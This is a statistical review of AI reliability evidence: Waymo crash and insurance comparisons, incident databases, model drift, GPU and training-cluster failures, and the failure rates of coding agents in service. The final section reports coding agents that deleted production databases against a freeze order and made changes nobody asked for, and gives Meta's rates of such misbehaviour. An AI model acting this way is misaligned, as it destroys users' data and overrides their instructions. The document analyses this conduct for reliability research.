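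From 2021 to 2024, Waymo's driverless cars drove 49.957 million miles and had 64 crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police. Human drivers in the same areas had 901,525 police-reported crashes in 221,992 million miles, leaving out freeways.

1. Waymo's rate is 64/49.957 = 1.28 crashes per million miles, and the human rate is 4.06.
2. The ratio is 0.32, or 68% fewer crashes.
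3. The standard error of the ratio's logarithm is √(1/64 + 1/901,525) = 0.125, nearly all of it from Waymo's 64 crashes.
4. Dividing and multiplying the ratio by exp(1.96 × 0.125) = 1.28 gives a 95% interval from 0.25 to 0.40.

The interval covers only random variation, and the result depends more on which crashes are counted. Companies had to report almost any contact, while human drivers often don't report even crashes that cause injuries. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the crash descriptions and judged which crashes a person would have reported. Of 372 Waymo driverless crashes, they judged that a person would have reported 25 and might have reported another 39, and they counted all 64. Waymo's crash rate would have been 88% lower than the human rate if they had counted only the 25, and 1.8 times the human rate if they had counted all 372.

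The analyst must also count crashed vehicles, not crashes, for both the fleet and human drivers. A collision between two human drivers is one crash but involves two vehicles, and the total mileage includes both vehicles' miles. In 2022, US drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing a fleet's crashed-vehicle rate with the human crash rate would overstate the fleet's relative risk by a factor of about 1.8.

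### Waymo's own studies

Waymo's researchers have published a series of these comparisons. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) reports that Kusano and colleagues (2024) found 55% fewer police-reported crashes than the human benchmark over 7.1 million miles, and 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury. The injury result rests on few crashes. If the benchmark was about 3 injury crashes per million miles, Waymo's cars had roughly 4 when 21 were expected, and the uncertainty interval would run from about 50% to 95% fewer.

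Kusano and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and 11 types of crash. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* reports the main results as 85% fewer serious injuries, 96% fewer intersection crashes and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes. At the benchmark Waymo now uses, 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, an 85% reduction means about 2 crashes where 12 would be expected. With so few crashes, the uncertainty interval for the reduction runs from about 40% to 98%.

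Waymo's newest release covers 271.3 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas, up to June 2026. It includes the percentage reductions and the number of crashes avoided, which together determine the counts in the table. The intervals are exact Poisson, with the benchmark treated as known.

| Outcome | Human benchmark, per million miles | Expected crashes | Waymo's crashes | Reduction (95% interval) |
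|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 1,024 | 183 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 437 | 80 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 58 | 3 | 95% (85–99%) |

These comparisons include crashes that were the other driver's fault. Waymo avoided the most injury crashes at intersections, where it had 15 against an expected 404, a reduction of 96%. Front-to-rear injury crashes fell by only 48%, to 88 against an expected 169. They now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, and in many of them another driver probably ran into the Waymo. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did. Waymo's cars were hit from behind only 40% less often, and the uncertainty interval for that figure included no difference.

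### Insurance claims

Insurance claims avoid some of the problems with crash reports. An insurer records a liability claim the same way whether or not the car had a driver, and it has a financial reason to establish who was responsible. The claim rate therefore measures how often the car was liable for damage or injury, not how often it was in a crash.

Di Lillo and colleagues (2024) compared claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with claims against human drivers from matching postcodes. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked on the study with Waymo, and several of the authors also worked on Waymo's crash studies. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) gives the claim counts.

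| Type of claim | Waymo's claims | Reduction against all human-driven cars (approximate 95% interval) | Reduction against newer cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 9 | 88% (77–95%) | 86% |
| Bodily injury | 2 | 92% (71–99%) | 90% |

The intervals come from the claim counts and treat the human rate as fixed. The last column uses human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have more safety equipment. This comparison shows that Waymo's advantage is not mainly due to its newer cars.

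Insurance claims are limited as evidence because they are rare and can be filed long after a crash. Waymo had only 11 in 25.3 million miles, or 0.43 per million miles. A count made soon after the miles were driven can be too low unless the insurer allows for late injury claims.

### Analyses from outside Waymo

*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared crash rates in San Francisco for Uber drivers, cars with safety drivers, and the driverless cars of Waymo and its former rival Cruise. It found that cars with safety drivers crashed about as often as human drivers, and that Cruise's driverless cars crashed more often than Waymo's. The comparison is useful because it includes a second company and professional drivers in the same city. But the rates range from 14 to 64 crashes per million miles, far above the police-reported rate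 of 4.06, so they must include many minor contacts. Waymo had also driven only about a million driverless miles in the pilot, and Cruise about three quarters of a million in all.

In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang, who lists no institution, compares the mix of crash types for automated vehicles and human drivers, which requires no mileage data. The automated sample contains 828 crashes from 2021 to 2024, from every company that reported, and the human sample comes from national police records. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large in the automated sample as in the human one, and the share of single-vehicle crashes was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large. In rear-end crashes above a severity threshold, automated cars struck another vehicle about an eighth as often as they were struck, while for human drivers the two are equally common.

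A fleet's mix of crash types cannot show whether the fleet is safe, because doubling the crashes of every type would leave the mix unchanged. The result for turning crashes is also less certain than the one for single-vehicle crashes. The companies wrote the crash descriptions, a language model sorted them into types, and the federal data have no field that could confirm which crashes involved a turn across another vehicle's path. In 26 cases, the contact points showed that the automated car struck the other vehicle, but the language model's classification matched in only 7.

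### Is the rate the same in every city?

A single fleet-wide rate describes Waymo's injury crashes fairly well. The rate per million miles is 0.56 in Phoenix (52 crashes), 0.67 in San Francisco (55), 0.86 in Los Angeles (58), 0.52 in Austin (11) and 0.81 in Atlanta (7). The Pearson ratio φ is about 1.6 with four degrees of freedom, and variation this large would occur by chance nearly a fifth of the time. The human benchmark varies much more, from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Most of the difference between the 65% reduction in Los Angeles and the 90% reduction in San Francisco therefore comes from the benchmark.

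The rate of all reported crashes, including minor ones, does differ between cities. Jang's pricing paper covers 648 Waymo crashes between June 2025 and April 2026 and puts the rate per million miles at 2.9 in Phoenix, 7.0 in San Francisco, 7.2 in Los Angeles and 10.2 in Austin. However, Jang had to estimate each city's mileage, and did so from its share of all Waymo's miles up to December 2025. The fleet has since grown faster outside Phoenix. Comparing those totals with Waymo's June 2026 figures shows that Phoenix had about 26% of the four cities' new miles, not the 40% Jang assumed, and Austin had 11%, not 6%.

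If the 2026 shares held throughout Jang's period, the rates would be about 4.5 in Phoenix, 5.0 in Los Angeles, 5.7 in Austin and 7.0 in San Francisco. The true values probably lie between these and Jang's. The cities would still differ by more than chance would explain, but by much less than in Jang's figures.

Jang also tested how well the model predicts crashes in a new city by fitting it to three cities and forecasting the fourth. A model with a single pooled rate had a total log-likelihood of −133, against −28 for one that gave each city its own random effect (higher is better). The second model did better because it allows for a wider range of rates, not because it forecasts each new city's rate accurately. Three other versions, which borrowed more from cities with similar streets, scored about −30. In Jang's simulations, detecting whether street similarity helps took about 12 cities.

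The paper's forecasts for new cities are clearly too low. The median forecasts are 0.7 crashes per million miles in Miami, 1.2 in Boston and 1.0 in Denver, but every city in the data has a rate of at least 2.9. The likely reason is that the forecasting formula leaves out the effect of the software version. The version in nearly all the crash records multiplies the rate by about six, and including this effect would raise the forecasts to roughly 4 to 7, in line with the existing cities. An insurer that used the published medians would charge far too little.

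### Is it the same over time and across software versions?

Teoh and colleagues counted 16 Waymo crashes in 9.12 million miles in 2023 and 47 in 39.985 million miles in 2024, so the observed rate fell from 1.75 to 1.18 per million miles. The ratio of the 2024 rate to the 2023 rate is 0.67, with a 95% interval from 0.38 to 1.18, so the data are consistent with no change.

Waymo's reported reduction in serious crashes rose from 85% at 56.7 million miles to 92% in its release to December 2025, 94% in the release to March 2026 (over 220 million miles; Waymo, 2026) and 95% in June. These figures don't establish a steady improvement, because each release includes all the earlier miles. The last three releases all imply about 3 serious crashes, so the percentage rose across them because the miles grew while the count stayed about the same.

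If the serious-crash rate was constant, there was about a 25% chance that all 3 crashes would fall in the first 171 million miles, so their timing is no evidence of improvement. The count for recent months may also be incomplete, because Waymo relies on police reports for this outcome and marks a case as unknown until it gets one. The reduction in injury crashes was 82% in both March and June, close to the 80% in the first study.

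Raw counts are even harder to interpret over time. Enrico (2026), in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*, reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as the fleet grew, while the rate per mile fell. NHTSA also raised its reporting threshold for minor crashes in June 2025 (Waymo, 2025, release notes), so the count of reported crashes would drop then even if the cars drove exactly as before.

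Nobody outside Waymo can test whether the crash rate is constant across software versions, because Waymo doesn't publish miles by version. Waymo pools its releases, since splitting the miles would leave too few crashes in each part. The federal records name only three versions in Jang's data, and one of them accounts for about 99% of the crashes. Jang's model gives that version a rate about 14 times that of the next one, but the gap probably reflects how the model divided the miles among versions.

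Pooling crash records across software versions could hide a bad release. If one version drove 10 million miles with ten times the human rate of serious crashes, it would cause about 21 such crashes, but the total across all versions would be 24, still 59% below the 58 expected from human drivers.

### One fault in thousands of cars

Human drivers mostly make their mistakes separately, but every car in a fleet can run the same software. In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). These events had one cause, so they were not independent.

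A single crash can also involve several Waymos. In November 2026, a speeding car in Phoenix hit a stopped Waymo and pushed it into another, according to The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis*. One person had life-threatening injuries. Waymo counts crashed vehicles, so this one crash could add 2 to a total of 3 serious crashes.

Clustering makes little difference to the conclusion for common outcomes. If the variance of the injury-crash count (183) were four times the Poisson value, the interval for the estimated reduction would widen from 79–85% to about 76–87%. Clustering matters more for rare outcomes, because a fault that appeared in only one release could cause several deaths before engineers fixed it, and data from earlier miles would not reveal it.

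### How well the human benchmark matches

For injury crashes in San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 per million miles, while the benchmark from Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety is about 1.3. The gap is far larger than sampling error allows, and several methodological choices contribute to it.

- Roads. Both leave out freeways. Waymo also weights the human rate towards the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, which are often dense and have higher crash rates. Teoh and colleagues used the whole San Francisco urban area, including Oakland.
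- Under-reporting. Waymo assumes that people fail to report 32% of injury crashes, and raises the human rate to allow for this. Without that adjustment, its 82% reduction would be 74%. Waymo's intervals do not include the uncertainty in the 32%, which may also differ between cities.
- Time of day. Crash rates are higher late at night, but neither comparison adjusts for this because the human mileage data are annual totals. About 41% of Waymo's crashes in Teoh and colleagues' study happened in the dark, against 27% of human ones. If Waymo's cars drive more at night, the benchmark is too easy on human drivers, and the true reduction is larger.
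- Drivers. The benchmark includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. It shows what would happen if a Waymo replaced the average driver, but not whether a Waymo is safer than a sober and attentive one.

Estimates of human mileage are uncertain. The official estimate for Phoenix fell by 18% between 2023 and 2024, which raised the calculated human crash rate there by about a fifth. Teoh and colleagues suspected a data error or a change in reporting, but found that the drop did not affect their conclusions.

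Empty cars also make injury counts harder to interpret, because a car with nobody in it has fewer people to injure. Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California in the third quarter of 2026 carried no passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). In Jang's crash-type study, 44% of the more severe crashes with someone in the car caused an injury, compared with 14% of those with an empty car. Jang estimates that this explains about 42% of the gap in severity between automated and human crashes.

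By a rough calculation, these choices together could lower the estimated reduction in injury crashes from 82% to 59%, which is still large. If every Waymo had been occupied and injuries had risen in proportion to Jang's figures, Waymo would have had about 285 injury crashes instead of 183. Without the under-reporting adjustment, the expected number would be about 696 instead of 1,024.

The airbag figures support the view that the reduction is real. Airbags deploy whether or not the car has a passenger, and Waymo does not adjust that benchmark for under-reporting, yet the reduction is also 82%.

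### Driven miles and the 275 million

Under the RAND calculation, a fleet must drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is below the US average of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026, including about 50 million in the last three months, so at that pace it would have passed 275 million in July.

The miles count in full only if nobody died. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes of automated vehicles in the federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024. Waymo's newest release combines deaths with serious injuries, so at most 3 of the crashes it counts were fatal. The table shows what each possible number of fatal crashes would mean.

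| Fatal crashes by June 2026 | Upper bound on the rate, per 100 million miles | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 275 million |
| 1 | 1.75 | 435 million |
| 2 | 2.32 | 578 million |
| 3 | 2.86 | 711 million |

The June record falls just short of RAND's standard if it includes no fatal crashes, and well short if it includes even one. In August 2026, a man in Dallas died after a car hit him and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Dallas is not among the five areas in Waymo's mileage, and the other car hit the man first. But RAND's benchmark counts all road deaths regardless of fault, so an analyst who excludes this one would need to exclude similar deaths from the human figure.

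RAND's benchmark is also a poor match for robotaxis, because it covers all US roads and counts deaths instead of crashed vehicles. On the city streets in Teoh and colleagues' study, human drivers were involved in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, about twice the RAND figure. At that rate, human drivers would have had about 6 fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles. Waymo's record would be statistically significantly better with 0 or 1 fatal crashes, just short of significance with 2, and clearly short of it with 3.

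RAND's figure of 11 billion miles was for a fleet only 20% safer than human drivers. If Waymo's cars have 80% fewer fatal crashes than the human rate of 2.2, about 350 million miles would give an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. At its spring pace, the fleet would have reached that total around the end of November 2026. This estimate assumes that deaths have fallen by as much as injuries, which is what the test would be meant to check.

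### Which outcomes have enough data

Waymo has driven enough miles for a firm statistical conclusion about injury crashes and airbag deployments, both overall and in each of its five areas. This is also true of serious crashes overall, though the size of the reduction is uncertain. Waymo had no serious crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had about 2 over the same mileage, so a count of zero would be unsurprising even if Waymo's cars were no safer. In Austin, where human drivers would have had between 3 and 4, the evidence is borderline.

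There is not yet enough evidence for a conclusion about deaths. Waymo says its mileage is too small to test for a difference in fatal crashes, so it does not report them separately. Its freeway mileage is also too small to compare. Mileage for individual software versions and for other companies' driverless cars is not public, so more driving will not make a comparison possible until the companies publish it.

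## Incident reports, service logs and hardware records

Analysts can calculate Waymo's crash rate because the company publishes its mileage. For most other AI systems, the public record lists failures but not how much the systems were used.

### Counts without exposure

The AI Incident Database collects cases, mainly from news reports, in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. Hong and colleagues read the 126 incidents it held in 2021 and judged that 72 concerned reliability, including 29 in which people died or were injured. The database held 878 incidents when Zheng and colleagues described it and 1,200 by October 2025.

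The expected number of incidents in such a database is a product of three things:

incidents = failure rate × exposure × share of failures reported.

The database gives only the number of reported incidents, which rose about ninefold between 2021 and 2025. Assuming journalists reported a constant share of failures, the failure rate more than halved if the use of AI grew twentyfold, and roughly tripled if use only tripled. The figure of 29 in 72 is also hard to interpret, because a fatal crash is much more likely to reach the news than a mislabelled photograph.

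Self-driving cars offer a way to check how much such a database can show, because California also collects collision reports and test mileage. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison using methods from disease surveillance. The database contained 75 self-driving incidents between July 2014 and February 2025, covered by 565 news reports. The monthly number of incidents was almost unrelated to the monthly number of collisions reported to the state (correlation 0.12). The paper also sorts months into six phases, such as "rapid expansion", according to the level and trend of the counts. The phases from the two sources agreed in 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected by chance.

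News coverage explains part of the mismatch. After Cruise suspended its service in October 2023, its collisions fell almost to zero, but incidents in the database rose, which Abraham and colleagues attribute to press attention. Journalists also miss most crashes. The database lists 39 incidents across all companies in the four years to November 2024, while Teoh and colleagues counted 372 crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars alone in roughly the same period.

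### Incidents per mile

Abraham and colleagues then divided the incidents by the autonomous miles that companies had reported to California. Raw counts rose by 0.006 incidents per month, while the rate fell by 0.023 incidents per million miles per month. Neither trend was statistically significant (p = 0.775 and p = 0.274). The researchers still consider the difference in direction important, because it suggests that more driving, not more dangerous driving, explains the number of incidents.

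The rising count and the falling rate appear to cover different years, which weakens the contrast between them. The rising count comes from the whole series, 2014 to 2025, but the mileage data cover only December 2020 to November 2024. For those four years, Abraham and colleagues also report a count trend of −0.007 per month, so the count and the rate both fell.

The p-value for the rising count looks wrong as well. A second regression on the same series, using a method designed for counts, found that incidents rose by 44% every 37 months (p = 0.007). Its slope is almost the same, about 0.006 per month. The long-term rise in reported incidents is therefore probably real, but the fall per mile could easily be chance.

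The rate of 1.67 incidents per million miles comes from dividing 39 incidents by 23.4 million miles, but the two figures cover different sets of cars. The mileage covers only California, although some of the incidents happened in other states. Some incidents involve Tesla's driver-assistance software, which a human supervises, and one of them is an allegation that Tesla misrepresented what its software could do. The mileage comes from companies' reports on their test programmes and seems to omit most of the paid service. Waymo's driverless cars alone drove about 40 million miles across all their cities in 2024, more than the 23.4 million counted for all companies over four years.

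Both errors make the rate too high. They also distort the trend, because driverless service grew fastest at the end of the period. Adding the missing miles would probably make the rate fall faster, so Abraham and colleagues' interpretation may be right even though their data don't establish it.

Deepfakes have no record of use comparable to vehicle mileage. Abraham and colleagues measured exposure by the number of stars, a kind of public bookmark, that eight deepfake programs had on the software site GitHub, with older stars counting for less. They concluded that the risk jumped in March 2022 and stayed high. The result held whether a star lost half its weight in 6, 12 or 24 months, but this doesn't test whether stars track use. A person who stars a program may never run it or may make a thousand videos with it.

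### Predictors that age

A researcher with dated records can train a predictor on early data and count its errors on later data. This supplies the missing denominator, the total number of predictions, so the error rate is known for each month. In a simple model of gradual decay, the rate rises a little every month as the world drifts away from the training data, while in a simple model of abrupt decay it stays level until something changes and then jumps.

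*Temporal Generalization* (2025) found evidence of gradual degradation. It compared a model trained once, in January 2012, with one that its developers updated every month, and the performance gap between them widened over time. The updated model is a good control because both models do worse in months that are harder to predict.

Some computer capacity forecasts lost accuracy abruptly. *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025) tracked 16 forecasts, eight of processor use and eight of memory use, and found no gradual decline in accuracy common to all of them. On one machine, errors rose sharply in the first weeks, then fell as its workload came to resemble the training data again. On another, errors jumped between weeks 20 and 25.

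These findings are compatible, because an average over many abrupt changes can look gradual. Suppose 1,000 forecasters each start with a 2% error rate and jump to 6% on a random day of the year. Their average error rate rises in a nearly straight line and reaches about 4% by midyear, although no forecaster ever has a 4% error rate. As with the agent tasks of unequal difficulty, the pooled curve doesn't show how any individual case behaves.

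The difference affects when to retrain. In this example, retraining every January leaves an average error rate of 4%, while monitoring each forecaster and retraining it within two weeks of a jump would cut the average to about 2.2%. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) proposes a policy of this type. It treats reliability as a state that changes from one period to the next, made up of how well the model separates cases from non-cases and how closely its stated probabilities match what happens. The policy uses the current state and signs of drift to decide when to intervene, weighing the benefit of intervening against the resources it requires.

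The speed of decay is a poor measure on its own, because a predictor that guesses at random would not decay at all. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) tested medical prediction models on later years of hospital records. At Duke, one of the two hospital systems in the study, a model trained on a single year lost 11.5% of its performance within two years. In one comparison, a method that prepares for the least favourable past conditions lost only 1.8% over eight years, but it had the lowest worst-case performance of the methods tested.

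These were tests on stored records, so they don't show how often medical AI makes errors in clinical use. To estimate that rate from reports of device failures, a regulator would also need to know how many patients each device had assessed.

### Lifetimes of Titan's processors

Hardware records are much better, because operators know how many processors they have and how long each has run. The largest public example comes from Titan, a US supercomputer that operated from 2012 to 2019 with 18,688 graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip that does most of the arithmetic in machine learning. Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues (2020) analysed more than 100,000 years of combined GPU operation in *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* and found that reliability depended on how well heat could escape.

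*A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) fits a full model to the 19,319 GPUs installed in the Titan supercomputer before 2016. Among these GPUs, 3,093 had a double-bit error, in which two bits of memory flip at once, and 1,127 had an off-the-bus failure, in which the computer loses its connection to the GPU. The other 15,099 were still working when their records ended. Titan used more than 30,000 GPUs over its life, counting replacements.

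The study compared Weibull and lognormal lifetime models, with and without a random effect for each of the 200 cabinets. The table gives a score for how well each model predicts one GPU's outcome from the others. Lower scores are better.

| Effect of cabinet location | Weibull | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28,138 | 28,073 |
| Independent for each cabinet | 26,391 | 26,401 |
| Similar for cabinets with close connections | 26,273 | 26,289 |

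Including location improved the score by about 1,800 points, while the choice between the two distributions changed it by only 16 in the best pair of models. Location also affected which distribution looked better, and an analyst who ignored it would have chosen the lognormal.

A constant hazard fits these failures badly. The fitted Weibull shape for off-the-bus failures is about 5, so the hazard at four years was about 16 times the hazard at two. Double-bit errors had two peaks, the first at around 3.5 years, close to the peak for off-the-bus failures. Min and colleagues therefore modeled these errors with a mixture of two Weibull distributions and suggest that they had two causes. One component makes up about 60% of the mixture and has a shape of about 7, so its hazard rises even more steeply than that of off-the-bus failures. The data are too sparse to show whether the hazard of the other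 component rises or falls.

In a cabinet one standard deviation worse than average, GPU lifetimes before an off-the-bus failure were about 12% shorter. This almost doubles the hazard at any given age, because the hazard rises so steeply with age. Cabinets that were worse for one kind of failure tended to be worse for the other, with a correlation of 0.92. GPUs at the top of a cabinet, where the air is warmer, failed sooner than those at the bottom. *SSH-Net* (2026) found the same pattern, but it used the same records.

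The shape parameter of 5 probably reflects a defect in Titan's GPUs rather than how GPUs age in general. Both kinds of failure were typical signs of faulty resistors on the GPU boards, and Min and colleagues left out the GPUs installed from 2016 on because those failed by a different mechanism. A failure model fitted to one batch of hardware can therefore be wrong for the next, just as one fitted to one version of a learned system can be wrong for the next version.

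### Interruptions in training clusters

Developers train large AI models on thousands of GPUs that work in step, so one failure usually stops the whole job. The job's failure rate is then the sum of the failure rates of its parts, and doubling the number of GPUs should halve the average time between failures.

*Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) analyses 11 months of data from two Meta clusters with a combined 24,000 GPUs, covering 4 million jobs and 150 million GPU-hours. Its model predicts mean time to failure from job size, and the predictions matched the records for jobs of up to about 4,000 GPUs. Estimates for larger jobs require extrapolation, and they differ.

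*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports that Meta's Llama 3 training run used 16,384 GPUs and had a hardware failure about every 2.78 hours. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) measured 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. They also state that a job with 100,000 GPUs fails every 18 minutes. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites an estimate of 30 minutes for a job of that size. The table converts these figures to a common unit, assuming eight GPUs per server.

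| Job | Time between failures | Failures per 1,000 servers per day |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 16,384 GPUs | 2.78 hours | 4.2 |
| Meta, about 32,000 GPUs | 2.6 hours | 2.3 |
| 100,000 GPUs, 30-minute estimate | 30 minutes | 3.8 |
| 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues | 18 minutes | 6.4 |

At the rate that Salpekar and colleagues measured, a job with 100,000 GPUs would fail every 50 minutes, not every 18. A larger job may well fail more often per server, since its network has to link several buildings, but then the job's failure rate is no longer the sum of its parts' rates. This difference also affects their argument for a new training method. If each failure stops the job for 10 minutes, ordinary training is productive 44% of the time with a failure every 18 minutes and 80% of the time with one every 50. The new method is productive 80% of the time with a failure every 18 minutes.

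The failure rate also varies over time. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025) cites a finding that the failure rate of a 16,000-GPU cluster varied sevenfold, which is hard to reconcile with a constant rate. In theory, the combined failures of many independent machines resemble a Poisson process with a constant rate even if each machine wears out, provided that their ages are well mixed. If a cluster's GPUs all arrived together, as most of Titan's did, their ages are not mixed, and the cluster's total failure rate rises as they age.

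Failures also cluster on particular machines. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions caused by numerical errors to just seven servers. If the 37 had struck at random among 4,000 servers, the chance of even two hitting the same server would have been only about 15%. This is a clear example of frailty, and removing the seven servers would have prevented 5% of all the job's interruptions. *AIReSim* (2026), a simulator of training clusters, accordingly separates random failures, which an operator usually can't avoid, from systematic ones, which an operator can avoid by not using certain servers. Kokolis and colleagues run health checks every five minutes so that a job does not restart on the machine that has just stopped it.

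Some numerical errors corrupt a calculation without stopping it. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports that Meta attributed six interruptions in 54 days of Llama 3 training to such silent errors, and that Google estimated one every week or two while training Gemini. These counts are lower limits because unnoticed errors are not logged.

The parts that fail most differ between clusters. Memory caused 23% of the interruptions that Salpekar and colleagues counted, more than any other single cause. On Delta, a US research supercomputer, GPU memory was over 30 times more reliable than the rest of the GPU (Cui, 2025, *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*). In the 428 failed training jobs behind *L4* (2025), network faults were the most common hardware cause. Some of this variation comes from definitions, since Cui counted logged errors and Salpekar and colleagues counted interruptions.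 Causes also change within one company. At Meta, faults in the GPUs' computing units were once the leading cause, but they fell to fourth after engineers fixed specific faults and isolated bad GPUs. A firmware bug in storage drives also helped turn a negligible category into the second largest.

### Agents in service

Public knowledge of agent failures in service comes mostly from individual cases. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes a Replit agent that deleted a founder's production database despite an explicit order to freeze changes, and a Cursor coding agent that deleted a production database and its backups in about nine seconds. Operators can learn from these cases to restrict an agent's permissions, but nobody knows how many runs took place for each deletion.

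The best figures that report failures as a share of runs come from Meta. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) randomly sampled about 42,800 coding-agent runs from five weeks of ordinary use by the company's developers, and used a language model to check each run for four kinds of misbehaviour.

| Misbehaviour | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Did not follow instructions | 16.0% |
| Repeatedly failed to use a tool correctly | 14.0% |
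| Made changes nobody asked for | 6.6% |
| Got stuck in a loop | 5.2% |
| Any of these | 29.2% |

The 29% total depends on the checker's accuracy. Nanda and colleagues required that at least 80% of the runs it flagged be real cases, so it could have correctly flagged as few as 23% of runs. The true share could also be above 29%, because the checker presumably missed some cases. The table doesn't measure severity. Most unrequested changes are probably minor edits, so the 6.6% figure is little help in estimating how often an agent deletes a database.

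Using a newer or larger model did not reduce every kind of failure. Runs with Claude Opus 4.5 ignored instructions less often than runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5 (13.2% against 18.7%) but got stuck in loops more often (3.6% against 2.2%). Some of these differences could come from developers giving the two models different tasks.

Nanda and colleagues also built a system that detects misbehaviour during a run and sends the agent a correction. Agents recovered in 91% of runs with a single correction, meaning they made progress and did not repeat the misbehaviour in the next 15 steps. Some agents would have recovered anyway, so a 15-day trial that used the system on half of the traffic is better evidence. In that trial, the system significantly reduced tool failures and the number of times engineers had to step in per session.

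Pan and colleagues concluded in 2026 that researchers cannot fit failure-rate models to deployment data because they lack a field repository that records agents' failures together with exposure, software versions, tools and repairs. This still appears to be true. OpenAI's comparison of forecasts with production traffic gives rates per 100,000 replies, but for chat conversations rather than agents. Meta's figures support a Bernoulli model with a run as the unit of exposure, but they don't include the length of each run or the step at which it went wrong. A 29.2% failure rate would imply a constant hazard of about 3.5% per step if all runs had 10 steps, and about 0.35% if they had 100.

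Meta could presumably publish more, because its correction system already checks runs at regular intervals and so records roughly when each problem begins. It checks about 8,000 runs a day, enough to estimate the daily misbehaviour rate to within one percentage point if the runs are independent. A change of about one and a half points between two days would be statistically significant, so Meta could test whether a new software version had changed the rate.

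For agents that keep a memory between sessions, a service log needs to record the age of each agent's memory as a measure of exposure, in addition to the number of sessions. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) found in a benchmark that such agents can get worse from session to session even if the underlying model never changes, because the stored memory drifts. Their replies can still look well formed as they decline. A log that counted only sessions would average new agents with old ones, so an influx of new users could hide the decline.
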